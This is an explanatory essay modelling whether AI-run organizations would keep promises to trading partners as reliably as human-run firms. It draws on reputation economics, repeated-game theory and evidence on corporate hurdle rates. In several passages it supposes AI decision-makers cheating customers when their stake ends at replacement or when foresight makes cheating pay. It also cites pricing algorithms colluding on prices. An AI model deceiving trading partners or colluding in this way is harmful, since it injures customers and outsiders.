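# Whether AI-run organizations would be more or less patient than human-run firms

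## Why reputation depends on patience

A firm's reputation is what its trading partners expect of it, given its past behavior. Economists study reputation as a private substitute for courts. A seller may keep a promise that no judge would enforce, because buyers who learn of a broken promise stop buying. This works only if the seller is patient enough, meaning that whoever makes its decisions gives enough weight to later payoffs compared with earlier ones. In most firms, people decide how much weight to give. In an AI-run organization, where AI systems make the main business decisions regardless of who owns it, the AI systems would decide, and they might give later profits more or less weight than human managers do.

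A clothing maker that sells its clothes as colourfast can use good dye, or it can use cheap dye and charge the same price. Buyers cannot test the claim in the shop and find out only after several washes. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a seller in this position delivers what it promised. They removed every reason to keep the promise except reputation, by assuming that no court enforces it and that managers care about wealth and place no value on honesty itself. They also made reputation about as strong as it could be, by assuming that buyers share information at no cost and never forget, and that a cheat cannot return to the same trade under a new name.

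A firm will still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good quality, because it earns nothing above its costs and so has nothing to lose from exposure. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the worst quality. Honest trade in good quality therefore requires a price above cost, a margin that Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". The firm must also value the future income from that margin more than the one-time gain from cheating.

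### The condition for honesty

Suppose the firm earns h a year above its costs from honest trade, for as long as the trade lasts. If it cheats, it earns a total of d a year, which is more than h, until its trading partners find out and stop dealing with it. After that it earns nothing from this trade. The detection time T is the calendar time from the start of cheating until the partners stop dealing with the firm. The effective discount rate R is the yearly rate at which later profits lose weight, so a dollar of profit t years from now counts as exp(-Rt) dollars today.

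Adding up the weighted profits gives

value of honest trade = h / R

value of cheating = d × (1 - exp(-RT)) / R

The R in the denominator cancels when the two are compared, and honesty pays if

exp(-RT) ≥ 1 - h/d

or, taking logarithms, if RT is no larger than -ln(1 - h/d). Because the rates are constant, the comparison comes out the same on every later date, and a firm for which honesty pays today has no reason to plan on cheating next year.

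The discount rate R and the time T that buyers take to catch cheating matter only through their product, RT. A firm that discounts twice as steeply behaves as well as before if buyers catch cheating in half the time, so quick detection can substitute for patience. If cheating earns twice as much as honest trade, the firm stays honest as long as RT is no more than about 0.69. That limit falls to about 0.288 if cheating earns four times as much, and to about 0.105 if it earns ten times as much.

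Klein and Leffler derived the same condition for discrete periods. In their model, buyers discover cheating one period after it happens, and a firm with interest rate r stays honest only if its profit in a cheating period is less than (1 + r)/r times its profit in an honest one. This multiple is 21 at an interest rate of 5% per period and a little over 9 at 12%. The formula gives the same multiples when T is one period and exp(-R) equals 1/(1 + r).

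An impatient seller can still be honest, but buyers have to pay more. The condition sets a minimum for h/d, the profit from honest trade as a share of the profit from cheating, and that minimum rises with R. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the price that guarantees quality rises with the interest rate. It also rises when information spreads poorly among buyers, when some of them forget, or when uninformed new buyers keep arriving. Part of the margin can take the form of assets that the firm loses if buyers leave, such as an expensive sign bearing its name. Klein and Leffler describe franchisers who keep control of the land the franchisee builds on, so that a franchisee who breaks the terms forfeits the building.

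### What goes into the discount rate

Three quantities make up R. The first is the cost of capital, or for a decision-maker who does not answer to investors, plain time preference: call the yearly rate r. Then there is ending risk, the yearly rate at which the decision-maker's stake in future profits may end, through closure, replacement or loss of the market. At an ending risk of q a year, the stake survives to time t with probability exp(-qt). Finally, trade may grow at a rate g, so that profits t years out are larger by a factor exp(gt). Multiplying the three factors gives exp(-(r + q - g)t), and therefore

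R = cost of capital + ending risk - growth of trade

The sums above are finite only if R is positive. If trade grows as fast as the other two rates together erode its value, the honest stream has no finite total and the formula h/R does not apply. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, discusses the same difficulty for players who do not discount at all, and gives two ways to handle it, either comparing average payoffs or preferring whichever stream eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Honesty is the better choice here by either test, because cheating brings in a limited amount and then nothing more.

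Klein and Leffler note that firms with growing demand need a smaller profit margin to stay honest, because they have more future business to lose.

Rasmusen shows in discrete time that the risk of ending has the same effect as an addition to the cost of capital. If a player has time preference ρ per period and the game stops after each period with probability ω, the player's discount factor (the value today of one unit of payoff next period) is (1 - ω)/(1 + ρ). A firm that cares little about next year can therefore have the same discount factor as a firm that doubts it will exist next year, and if they face the same terms of trade, they will make the same choice.

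The equivalence holds for a risk of ending but fails for a known end date. Klein and Leffler argue that if everyone knows the firm's last period, the firm will cheat in it because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers will therefore pay only for minimum quality in that period. This leaves no later custom at stake in the period before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first period, so no margin is large enough to secure good quality. If buyers know only that the firm will close some day, they cannot reason this way, and a margin can secure good quality. Rasmusen compares a game that lasts exactly eight periods with one that lasts eight on average. After seven periods, players of the first game have one period left, while players of the second still expect eight more. He adds that the result also fails if the risk of ending rises toward certainty over time, as human mortality does.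 The way an organization's decision-maker comes to an end therefore matters, as well as how soon it happens.

### A worked example

Suppose cheating pays four times as much as honest trade and buyers take a year to find out. Then d = 4h, and RT must not exceed about 0.288. The first column below describes a firm with a 12% cost of capital, 5% ending risk and 2% growth. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of the discount rates firms actually use. The second column differs only in that the decision-maker's stake ends after one year on average. An AI system might be in that position if its developer replaces it about once a year and it has no stake in what the business earns afterwards.

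| | Stake lasts 20 years on average | Stake lasts 1 year on average |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | 12% | 12% |
| Ending risk | 5% | 100% |
| Growth of trade | 2% | 2% |
| Effective discount rate R | 15% | 110% |
| Value of honest trade | 6.7h | 0.9h |
| Value of cheating, detection after 1 year | 3.7h | 2.4h |
| Longest detection time at which honesty pays | 23 months | about 3 months |

An ending risk of 100% a year is a rate, so the stake still has about a 37% chance of lasting the full year. The long-lived firm would stay honest even if cheating went unnoticed for nearly two years. A decision-maker with the short stake stays honest only if buyers would catch cheating within about three months, or if they pay more for good behaviour. If detection takes a year, the short-lived decision-maker needs honest profits of at least 67% of what cheating would bring, compared with 14% for the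 long-lived firm.

Changing the cost of capital by a few points has much less effect. At 20% instead of 12%, the first firm would have an R of 23% and would still be honest. Honesty in this example depends almost entirely on ending risk, but if the temptation were larger or detection slower, it would take a smaller rise in the cost of capital to make the firm dishonest.

### Caring, planning and expecting to be there

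People call a decision-maker "long-term" for at least three reasons: it cares about later payoffs (time preference), it expects to be there to receive them (ending risk), or it is good at working out what its actions will lead to (planning ability). The first two are separate parts of R. Planning ability is not in R because the derivation assumes that the firm can foresee what it would lose by cheating.

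An experiment on language models shows how much depends on that assumption. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, had two copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play a seller and a buyer repeatedly. In each round the seller chose high or low quality while the buyer chose whether to buy. If the buyer bought, the seller earned 3 for high quality and 4 for low. If the buyer stayed away, the seller earned nothing for low quality. The game ran for 200 guaranteed rounds, then continued with a probability of 0.75 after each round. With these payoffs, if buyers leave for good after one cheat, a seller needs a discount factor of only 0.25 (1 - 3/4) to stay honest, so the seller had ample reason to supply high quality.

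Kang varied only the way the model reasoned. In one version, the model predicted the partner's next move and picked the best reply. In another, it inferred the partner's strategy, and the procedure simulated several of the model's own candidate strategies against it and chose the best. Over 20 runs of each version, agents using one-step reasoning kept to high quality and steady purchases 0% of the time near the end of the guaranteed rounds, while agents that planned ahead did so 100% of the time. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy private results, the figures were 5% and 75%.

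The two versions had the same payoffs and the same chance of another round, so the stakes cannot explain the gap. They differed in whether the procedure considered later rounds when it chose a move. The 100% result is narrower than it appears, however, because the prompt told each agent to expect that its partner might well follow the cooperative strategy. The planner might have done worse with less favourable beliefs.

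Ability does not imply patience, either. The length of job an AI system can handle is usually measured by its task horizon, which is the longest task it completes at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. A system with a long task horizon can carry out a year-long plan, which could be a plan to cheat. In the second column of the table, a planner that foresees every consequence concludes, correctly, that it gains more by cheating. Better foresight makes a patient decision-maker more reliably honest and an impatient one more reliably dishonest.

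### What patience cannot do

Patience makes honesty possible but not certain. The theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again, explains why. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect (break a promise or cheat a partner for an immediate gain). In a single encounter, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) gives the basic result for repeated play. A single encounter is in equilibrium when nobody gains by changing their own action alone. If all players prefer another outcome to such an equilibrium, and they are patient enough, they can sustain the better outcome by threatening to return to the equilibrium for good after any deviation. The boycott in the clothing example is a threat of this kind.

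Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a much broader result. Players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. With three or more players, the theorem also needs a technical condition, which ensures that players can reward those who carry out a punishment. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players with a discount factor below one half defect in every round of every equilibrium. At one half, many new equilibria appear, including one in which players cooperate until someone defects. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If buyers expect cheap dye and pay accordingly, even a very patient maker does best by using cheap dye.

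Patience supports some outcomes that are bad for outsiders. Two patient sellers can keep prices high for their customers by threatening each other with a price war, by the same logic that keeps a seller honest. Kang cites research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly.

Rasmusen points out that with enough patience, any sequence of actions over a finite period is consistent with some equilibrium, so a record of cheating doesn't prove that an organization is impatient. Honesty is better evidence of patience, at least where cheating was tempting and neither the courts nor moral scruples would have prevented it.

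Patience still matters in practice. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory. Chance decided whether another round followed, except in control games, which had a fixed length. The prospect of further rounds reduced opportunism significantly, and by roughly as much as theory predicts. Kang, summarizing later experiments, adds that people often fail to cooperate even where cooperation is an equilibrium, because their choices depend so much on what they believe about their partner.

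Patience can also make cheating more attractive. The derivation assumed that the gain from cheating stops at detection, but cheating might leave the firm with a lasting income of k a year afterwards, perhaps because it has driven a rival out of business or taken control of a resource. If k is at least as large as h, no amount of patience makes honesty more profitable than cheating, and if k is larger than h, the more patient firm gains more by cheating. If k is 1.5h in the worked example and detection takes a year, cheating beats honest trade by about 2.0h for the decision-maker with R = 110% and by about 5.7h for the one with R = 15%.

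*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models conflict over time and finds that waste increases with the value the parties place on the future, the potential growth of resources, the size of the initial endowments and the effectiveness of conflict. Growth and a high regard for later payoffs also lower R and keep the clothing maker honest. Whether they restrain or embolden a firm depends on whether its partners can take the gains away once they discover that it cheated.

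## How patient human-run firms are

The worked example assumed that the ordinary firm had a 12% cost of capital. Most evidence on the rates firms actually use comes from their investment decisions. A firm considering a new factory turns it down if the expected return is below its hurdle rate, the lowest return it will accept. The hurdle rate serves as the firm's discount rate. At 8%, a dollar of profit ten years away counts for about 46 cents today, and at 16% it counts for about 23 cents.

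Firms use hurdle rates to judge factories and product launches rather than decisions about keeping promises, so these rates are indirect evidence of how a firm treats its reputation. Other evidence comes from what managers do when profits are about to disappoint investors, and from how long firms and their managers last.

### The returns firms demand

In the autumn of 1990, Poterba and Summers sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of the large US companies in the Fortune 1,000, asking what return they required from a typical project (*A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995). 228 executives answered at least part of it. The average required return, or hurdle rate, was 12.2% a year after tax and inflation. This was far higher than the returns investors had earned since the mid-1920s, which were about 7% a year after inflation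 on US shares and less than 2% on corporate bonds.

Two-thirds of the executives gave rates that included inflation, and Poterba and Summers converted these to real rates by assuming 5% inflation. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because executives who worried about short-sightedness may have been more likely to reply, and Poterba and Summers had no way to check this.

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses what managers tell investors on conference calls. Most publicly traded companies hold these calls regularly with analysts, and managers sometimes mention the return they require, known as the hurdle rate. Managers have reason to be accurate, because analysts can compare the figure with later results and lawyers can quote it in court. Gormsen and Huber's team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021. They recorded hurdle rates for 1,284 firms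 and, for a similar number, the perceived cost of capital, which is the firm's own estimate of the return its shareholders and lenders require.

The average hurdle rate was 15.7% and the average perceived cost of capital was 8.4%. More than half of this gap appears to arise because many firms leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and demand a higher return to compensate. In the 15% of cases where the firm had clearly counted all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, about three points above the average cost of capital. These figures appear to include inflation, so they are not directly comparable with the 12.2% from 1990. Large companies are also overrepresented. One of the hundred largest listed firms had a 50% chance of being in the dataset, compared with 3% for listed firms in general.

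Hurdle rates also respond slowly to financial markets. When a firm's perceived cost of capital rises by one percentage point, its hurdle rate rises by only about a quarter of a point over the next three to four years. The two move roughly one for one only over periods longer than ten years. In the United States, the gap between them widened by about 2.5 points between 2002 and 2021 because capital became cheaper and many firms did not change their hurdle rates. On the calls, many managers defended stable rates as a way to stop executives from pursuing growth for its own sake.

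Gormsen and Huber found that the gap grew mainly at firms with market power, which can charge well above cost without losing their customers to competitors. Firms with little market power could not sustain it. Market power both weakens and strengthens a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. Such a firm discounts later profits more steeply than its investors require, but it also earns a larger margin on honest trade and so has more to lose if customers leave.

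### Reasons for a high hurdle rate other than impatience

Senior managers may set a high hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from a project, because they think departments exaggerate their forecasts. Poterba and Summers point out that this unintentionally shortens the firm's horizon. Suppose a five-year project and a ten-year project are equally valuable, and staff overstate the income from each by 10% a year. If headquarters raises the hurdle rate instead of cutting the forecasts, the five-year project will look better. The firm then behaves impatiently even though nobody in it cares less about the future.

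Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan offer another explanation in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*. They find that firms behave as if they add a premium to their cost of capital, and they argue that its size depends on how much the firm gains by being able to postpone the investment. A firm that builds a factory cannot easily undo the investment, but if it waits a year it may learn whether demand will hold up. It therefore requires an especially good return to invest now.

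The value of waiting makes a firm slower to build a factory, but it also makes the firm slower to risk its reputation by cheating. An honest firm can still cheat next year, while a firm caught cheating cannot easily win its customers back. Any part of the hurdle rate that comes from the value of waiting should therefore not count towards the effective discount rate R.

Firms also apply different hurdle rates to different projects. In Poterba and Summers's survey, a firm's highest and lowest rates differed by 11.2 percentage points on average. A few executives explained why, and their answers suggested that strategic projects, such as entering a market or defending market share, face low rates. Keeping customers' trust is closer to defending market share than to replacing a machine, so firms may be more patient about reputation than their average hurdle rate implies. The evidence is weak because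 so few executives gave a reason.

### Pressure to meet profit targets

Public companies in the United States report their profits every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives what they would do if, near the end of a quarter, profits looked likely to fall short. About 80% said their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even if this sacrificed a little value. Separately, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make profits smoother from one period to the next.

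The survey covers 401 firms, with a response rate of 10.4%, and the answers describe intentions. Graham and colleagues add that the executives would sacrifice small or moderate amounts of long-term value. Most of them thought this was the right choice, because missing an earnings target by a cent or two can make investors suspect hidden problems, which the executives considered worse than losing some long-term value.

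By contrast, 81% of the executives Poterba and Summers surveyed in 1990 said their firm had never passed up a profitable investment because the stock market might punish it. The two surveys can be partly reconciled. Delaying a project by a quarter is a smaller step than abandoning it, and people may admit more readily to what they might do than to what they have done. Finance executives may also feel the pressure of quarterly targets more than chief executives do. Poterba and Summers's respondents were not entirely consistent, since on average they said they would raise long-term investment by about 21% if the market valued it properly.

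In a later survey, Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014) found that 79% of executives and board members felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years, while 73% thought their companies should plan at least three years ahead. The consultancy McKinsey and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board commissioned the survey, and the heads of both had publicly argued that short-termism was harming the economy.

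Company accounts suggest that some firms respond to this pressure by holding back research spending. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) compared listed US firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that just missed them, using data on about 1,500 firms from 1990 to 2018. Without manipulation, the two groups should be much alike. But research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the firms that just met the forecast, and growth in their patents over the following four years was 23 percentage points lower. Terry found no clear difference in spending on buildings and equipment. Accounting rules explain the contrast, because a firm must subtract research spending from profits at once but spreads the cost of a building over many years. Cutting research therefore raises this year's profit more than cutting the same amount of spending on buildings.

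*Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2025) uses the same comparison to study prices, which are more closely related to reputation. Markups, meaning the price as a multiple of the cost of producing one more unit, grew about 1.4 percentage points faster at firms that just met the forecast than at firms that just missed it. Two years later, a measure of how positively chief executives spoke about their customer base on conference calls had also fallen by almost 10% more at the firms that just met the forecast. This is consistent with firms sacrificing customer goodwill to reach a target. However, charging more is not cheating, since customers can see the price, and the sentiment measure rests on only 1,770 observations.

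Neither comparison proves that profit targets cause the cuts or price rises. Terry describes his as a way to detect manipulation, not an estimate of the effect of meeting a target, and Errico and colleagues say the same of theirs.

These results also do not translate easily into a discount rate. A manager can care about the future and still cut research this quarter to keep a job. In Terry's data, the chance that a chief executive or finance chief left in the following year averaged 12.3%. That chance was 2.8 percentage points higher after a narrow miss than after narrowly meeting the forecast, and pay was about 3.6% lower. If the miss causes these differences, a manager who leaves earns nothing afterwards, and future pay is worth about four years' salary today, then a narrow miss costs the manager about 15% of a year's pay. This overstates the cost for anyone who could find another job,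 but it shows why a manager who is not especially impatient might still put a short-term target first.

### The argument that short-termism is overstated

The economist Steven Kaplan and the legal scholar Mark Roe argue that critics exaggerate short-term thinking in companies. Terry's model gives this view some support, even though his data show research cuts. In the model, managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend more on them than the owners want, but profit targets restrain them. Terry estimates that this restraint raises the value of the firm by about 1%, but slows the growth of the whole economy by about 0.05 percentage points a year because other firms lose the benefit of the research. On this account, a cut in research may serve the owners' long-term interest while harming outsiders. This conclusion depends on the assumption that managers would otherwise overspend.

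Errico and colleagues build the same assumption into a model of pricing, where managers without profit targets would underprice to attract more customers than is profitable. In the model, profit targets raise markups by 0.2 percentage points and yearly profits by 1.2% at the average firm.

The claim that companies grow steadily more short-sighted is also hard to support. In 1990, after a decade of takeovers and complaints about Wall Street, only 24% of Poterba and Summers's respondents thought their firm's horizon had shortened over that time. They estimated that 21% of their research budgets went to projects not expected to pay off within five years, up from under 19% a decade earlier. Many of them had not held their jobs that long, so their memories of the earlier period are uncertain.

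Stock prices are also evidence against the complaint that the market ignores everything beyond the next quarter. Investors sometimes pay high prices for companies that have never made a profit, and the earnings that could justify those prices are all years away.

However, investors may pay a high price either because they discount those earnings only slightly or because they expect them to grow quickly. An investor who discounts at 15% and expects profits to grow by 10% a year forever will pay 20 times current profits, as will one who discounts at 8% and expects growth of 3%. Buyers of firms that have yet to make a profit may likewise be patient or merely optimistic. Some buyers may not care about distant profits and plan only to sell the shares soon at a higher price.

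Optimism can lead a firm to protect its reputation as a more patient firm would, because expected growth lowers R. But a loss-making firm may run out of money before that growth arrives, which adds to its ending risk. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 71% of executives at unprofitable firms said they might delay a worthwhile project to meet a profit target, compared with 51% at profitable ones.

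### Differences in ownership

If stock-market pressure makes firms impatient, firms without listed shares should behave differently. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, using a new dataset of more than 400,000 company-years from privately held US companies between 2001 and 2011. Private firms invested substantially more than listed firms of similar size in the same industry with similar opportunities. Their investment also responded about four times as strongly to changes in those opportunities. This is surprising because a listing gives a firm access to cheaper capital.

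Asker and colleagues then separated firms by how strongly share prices react to news about profits. Where prices do not react, managers gain nothing by making this year's profit look better, and the difference in responsiveness between listed and private firms disappeared. Where prices react strongly, listed firms responded less to new opportunities, while private firms' responsiveness did not change. This is the best evidence here that the pressure itself matters. The comparison still assumes that private firms face less of it, and responsiveness to opportunities is not a direct measure of patience.

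In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives at the 46 private firms were no less willing than those at public firms to sacrifice long-term value to meet a target. 86% said they might cut discretionary spending and 59% that they might delay a project, compared with 80% and 55% at public firms. Their reasons for meeting targets differed. Only 39% said it helped the share price, compared with 82% at public firms, but 70% said it helped them avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 27%. Private firms may therefore still face short-term pressure from lenders. With so few private firms in the sample, the similar willingness to cut spending or delay projects could partly be chance.

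A family that owns a private company and intends to hand it to its children has a stake that can outlast any chief executive. A foundation that may not sell its company has no heirs and can hold its stake indefinitely. Both arrangements reduce ending risk, provided that the business survives. They do not guarantee a low discount rate, since a family whose whole wealth is in one company may demand a high return for the risk, or may want dividends now.

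Comparisons between countries are only suggestive. Errico and colleagues note that firms in Japan and continental Europe typically have more concentrated ownership and put less emphasis on short-term financial goals than firms in the United States and Britain. Poterba and Summers also sent their questionnaire to large firms in Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Two-thirds of the Japanese firms that reported a hurdle rate used one below 10% before adjusting for inflation, so their inflation-adjusted rates were below the US average. The European average was 12.9% after inflation, slightly above the American one, but hardly any German firms replied.

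### How long firms and executives last

The risk that a firm will end is harder to establish than its hurdle rate, partly because companies disappear in different ways. Asker and colleagues observed in 2014 that the number of listed firms in the United States had more than halved since 1997. Halving over 17 years means a net loss of about 4% a year. New companies also listed during that time, so firms must have left the stock market at an average rate above 4% a year.

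A firm can leave the stock market without closing. Some firms fail, and their owners lose all future business. Others go private and carry on, or sell to a buyer who pays for the company's reputation, so the owners receive the value of later profits in the sale price. Ending risk should include only exits that destroy the owners' stake. It could be well below 4% a year for a firm that is more likely to find a buyer than to fail, and 10% or more for a weak firm in a declining industry. A firm with an even chance of surviving ten years has an ending risk of about 7% a year.

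Executives leave sooner, after about eight years for a chief executive or finance chief at the average turnover rate in Terry's data, 12.3% a year. The risk of departure adds roughly 13 percentage points to the rate at which the executive's own stake may end. FCLTGlobal's *Rising to the challenge of short termism*, from an organization that campaigns for long-term investment, states that chief executives' tenures have lengthened since 2009. A short tenure may make the firm itself less careful of its reputation, depending on whether departing managers keep a stake in the firm, such as shares.

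### A range for the effective discount rate

The following estimates combine these figures for listed firms. The discount rates are averages from Gormsen and Huber. The patient firm uses the perceived cost of capital, the middle firm uses the hurdle rate with all head-office costs counted, and the impatient firm uses the unadjusted hurdle rate. Ending risk and growth are assumptions, and growth includes inflation because the discount rates appear to include it. The last column applies to an executive of the middle firm who has no interest in its profits after leaving. As in the worked example, cheating earns four times as much as honest trade until customers find out.

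| | Patient firm | Middle case | Impatient firm | Executive of the middle firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 8.4% | 11.5% | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| Ending risk | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Growth of trade | 4% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Effective discount rate R | 6.4% | 14.5% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
| Longest detection time at which honesty pays | 4.5 years | 2 years | 13 months | about 1 year |

A reasonable range for human-run firms is therefore about 6% to 26% a year, with a middle value near 15%. The upper end is probably too high. If managers raise hurdle rates because projects often fail, the table counts some of that risk twice, once in the hurdle rate and again as ending risk. The unadjusted rate also includes head-office costs, which have nothing to do with patience. Treating yearly percentages as continuous rates adds as much as one more percentage point.

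The range describes firms at or near the averages, and individual firms vary more. Among the hurdle rates that Gormsen and Huber recorded, 5% were at or below 8% and 5% were at or above 27.5%. With the middle case's ending risk and growth, those rates give R values of 11% and 30.5%. In Poterba and Summers's survey, industry explained only 12% of the differences in hurdle rates among manufacturers, and standard measures of a firm's financial risk explained no more. An AI-run organization with an R of 20% would be less patient than the middle firm. It would be more patient than that firm's chief executive if the chief executive held no shares and expected to leave in about eight years.

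## Lifespan, speed and foresight

The chief executive in the last table is impatient mainly because the job will probably end within a decade. AI systems do not grow old, can decide faster than people, and may come to foresee the results of their decisions better. Lifespan affects the ending risk, speed affects the detection time, and foresight affects how much a decision-maker thinks it would lose by cheating.

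### What agelessness adds

A well-designed artificial mind could run indefinitely, because its owners could replace worn-out hardware without changing the mind. Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, calls such a mind ageless and counts this as one kind of immortality, although the mind could still die if it lost power, was damaged, or reached a permanent shutdown point set by its designers.

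Not aging therefore removes only the part of ending risk that comes from growing old. A 50-year-old manager in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying within a year. The executives in Terry's data left their jobs at a rate of 12.3% a year, nearly always for reasons other than death. An executive who could not age but faced the same boards and takeovers would have almost the same discount rate.

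Having no fixed end date may matter more. A manager who must retire at 65 has a known last year, which can undermine cooperation in the years before it. A decision-maker that does not age need not have a known last year.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, could pursue the same goals for millions of years if nothing outside disrupts it. The founders of a human institution cannot be sure that later members will share their goals. An AI-run institution could store exact copies of a system in many places, compare them to correct errors, and replace a working copy whose goals had drifted.

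A company already lasts in law until someone dissolves it, and it keeps its name, property and debts when its directors and shareholders change. Copying an AI system exactly would preserve the company's goals better than training staff does, but those goals could still be short-term, such as maximizing the current quarter's profit.

### How short-lived members sustain a lasting reputation

A firm's legal right to exist forever would be of little use if every manager cheated when close to retirement. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed why managers may not cheat. People with finite careers cooperate more in an organization that lasts forever, because their careers overlap and later members can respond to what earlier members did.

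A simple game shows how this works. Players in a long line each choose A or B once, and a player's payoff depends on that choice and the next player's. A player who chooses A receives 50 if the next player chooses A and 15 if the next player chooses B. A player who chooses B receives 70 if the next player chooses A and 30 if the next player chooses B.

Choosing A can be the better option even for a player who acts only once. Suppose each player chooses A only if all earlier players did. A player who chooses A then receives 50, while a player who chooses B receives 30 because the next player responds with B. For this to work, each player's payoff must arrive after the choice and depend on a successor who knows what the player chose.

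Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that players with finite lives can come close to sustaining any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. Some shirking at the end of a career does not end cooperation. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, describe equilibria in which members contribute until a certain age and then stop, as everyone expects. Cremer found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, since they have the most to gain from the organization's future.

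In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, Kreps (1990) gave short-lived people a stake in another way, by letting them sell the firm's name. An online summary of the chapter, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), describes a buyer who decides whether to trust a seller. The seller can honour the trust and earn 1 or abuse it and earn 2. A seller who lives forever stays honest if their discount factor is at least one half. A seller who lives for one period has no reason to be honest unless they own a name they can sell. Suppose they buy the name for a price p and can resell it for p at the end, provided that nobody has abused a buyer's trust under that name. Honesty then yields -p + 1 + p, or 1, and abuse yields 2 - p, so the short-lived seller is honest whenever p is more than 1.

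Itoh (2016) stresses in *A Retrospective* that in this theory the firm bears the reputation, not any individual. The firm's name matters only because a series of short-lived employers make decisions under it, and each has an interest in keeping it good.

One weakness of this arrangement is that a name is worth nothing if the next buyers do not expect it to matter. Another is that selling names delays part of the reward for honesty. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that when names can be sold, successful firms collect the full value of their reputation at the sale but earn smaller premiums while they operate.

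Slow detection also lets an owner cheat and sell the firm before anyone finds out. Suppose the owner of the long-lived firm in the worked example, which is worth 6.7h, sells it after about a year on average. Honesty is still worth 6.7h to this owner, because the sale price includes the rest of the firm's value. But cheating is worth 6.3h instead of 3.7h, because the owner will often have sold at full price before customers learn the truth. The longest detection time at which honesty is more profitable than cheating falls from 23 months to about 13. It would return to 23 months if the owner had to keep a full share of the later profits after leaving.

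Experiments suggest that people use these possibilities poorly. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998), students in Tilburg played the game with A and B, with a 90% chance after each choice that another player would follow. Only 5 of 31 choices were cooperative. In a second version, the students read advice to choose A as long as everyone before them had, with an explanation of why this was in their own interest. Cooperation rose to 11 of 30 choices.

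The students also wrote down full strategies, and Offerman and colleagues randomly combined these in a million simulated sequences. With the recommendation, cooperation started at 37% and fell to 7%, lower than the 18% without it. About two-fifths of the students who read the recommendation still chose B whatever had happened before. One such player was enough to end cooperation among all later players who strictly followed the recommendation.

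In *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), Xu and Potters compared organizations that replaced one member at a time with organizations that replaced both members at once. When members were replaced one at a time, newcomers paid attention to what had happened before they arrived, but cooperation was not substantially higher than when both were replaced together.

Copying may therefore matter more than agelessness. A human company can only guess at the strategies of the people it hires, and a few of them will defect whatever the company's history. An AI-run organization could fill every position with copies of a system it has tested, so each copy would have good grounds for predicting how its successor will act. This is an inference from the way cooperation broke down among the students. Copying also carries a risk, because if the system defects in a situation that nobody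 tested, every copy will defect in it.

### Retired models and their successors

AI companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. It offered GPT-4.5 to software developers as a preview in February 2025 and withdrew it that July. An AI-run organization might replace the model in charge every year or two, while the average chief executive stays for about eight years.

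Replacement makes the organization impatient only if the outgoing system's goal will no longer be served once it is gone. The system may care about the organization itself, for instance because its goal is the company's long-run profit whoever is in charge. It then loses nothing by being replaced, provided that it expects its successor to run the business well. Or it may want the profits for a further purpose that its successor shares, such as funding medical research, in which case the profits will still serve that purpose after it is replaced.

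The worked example shows the size of the difference for a system that runs the business for about a year.

| What the outgoing system cares about | Effective discount rate R | Longest detection time at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| The organization | 15% | 23 months |
| A goal that its successor shares | 15% | 23 months |
| A goal that its successor lacks | 110% | about 3 months |

The two systems' goals may also partly overlap. Suppose the successor will spend some share of the profits on what the outgoing system wants, and will continue whatever conduct it inherits. If dishonesty takes a year to detect, the outgoing system does better by being honest when that share is more than about a third. Nobody has measured the overlap, but a new model trained by the same developer for similar work might easily exceed that share, while one from a rival developer might not.

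A company's reputation survives a change of model if trading partners attach it to the company, as in Kreps's theory. But if they think the model determines how the company behaves, they may judge each new model afresh, which leaves the outgoing model with less of value to pass on. Itoh describes Kreps's idea of corporate culture as a set of principles for deciding what counts as fair dealing in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. A successor model that has the same goals but interprets those principles differently could break a promise without intending to.

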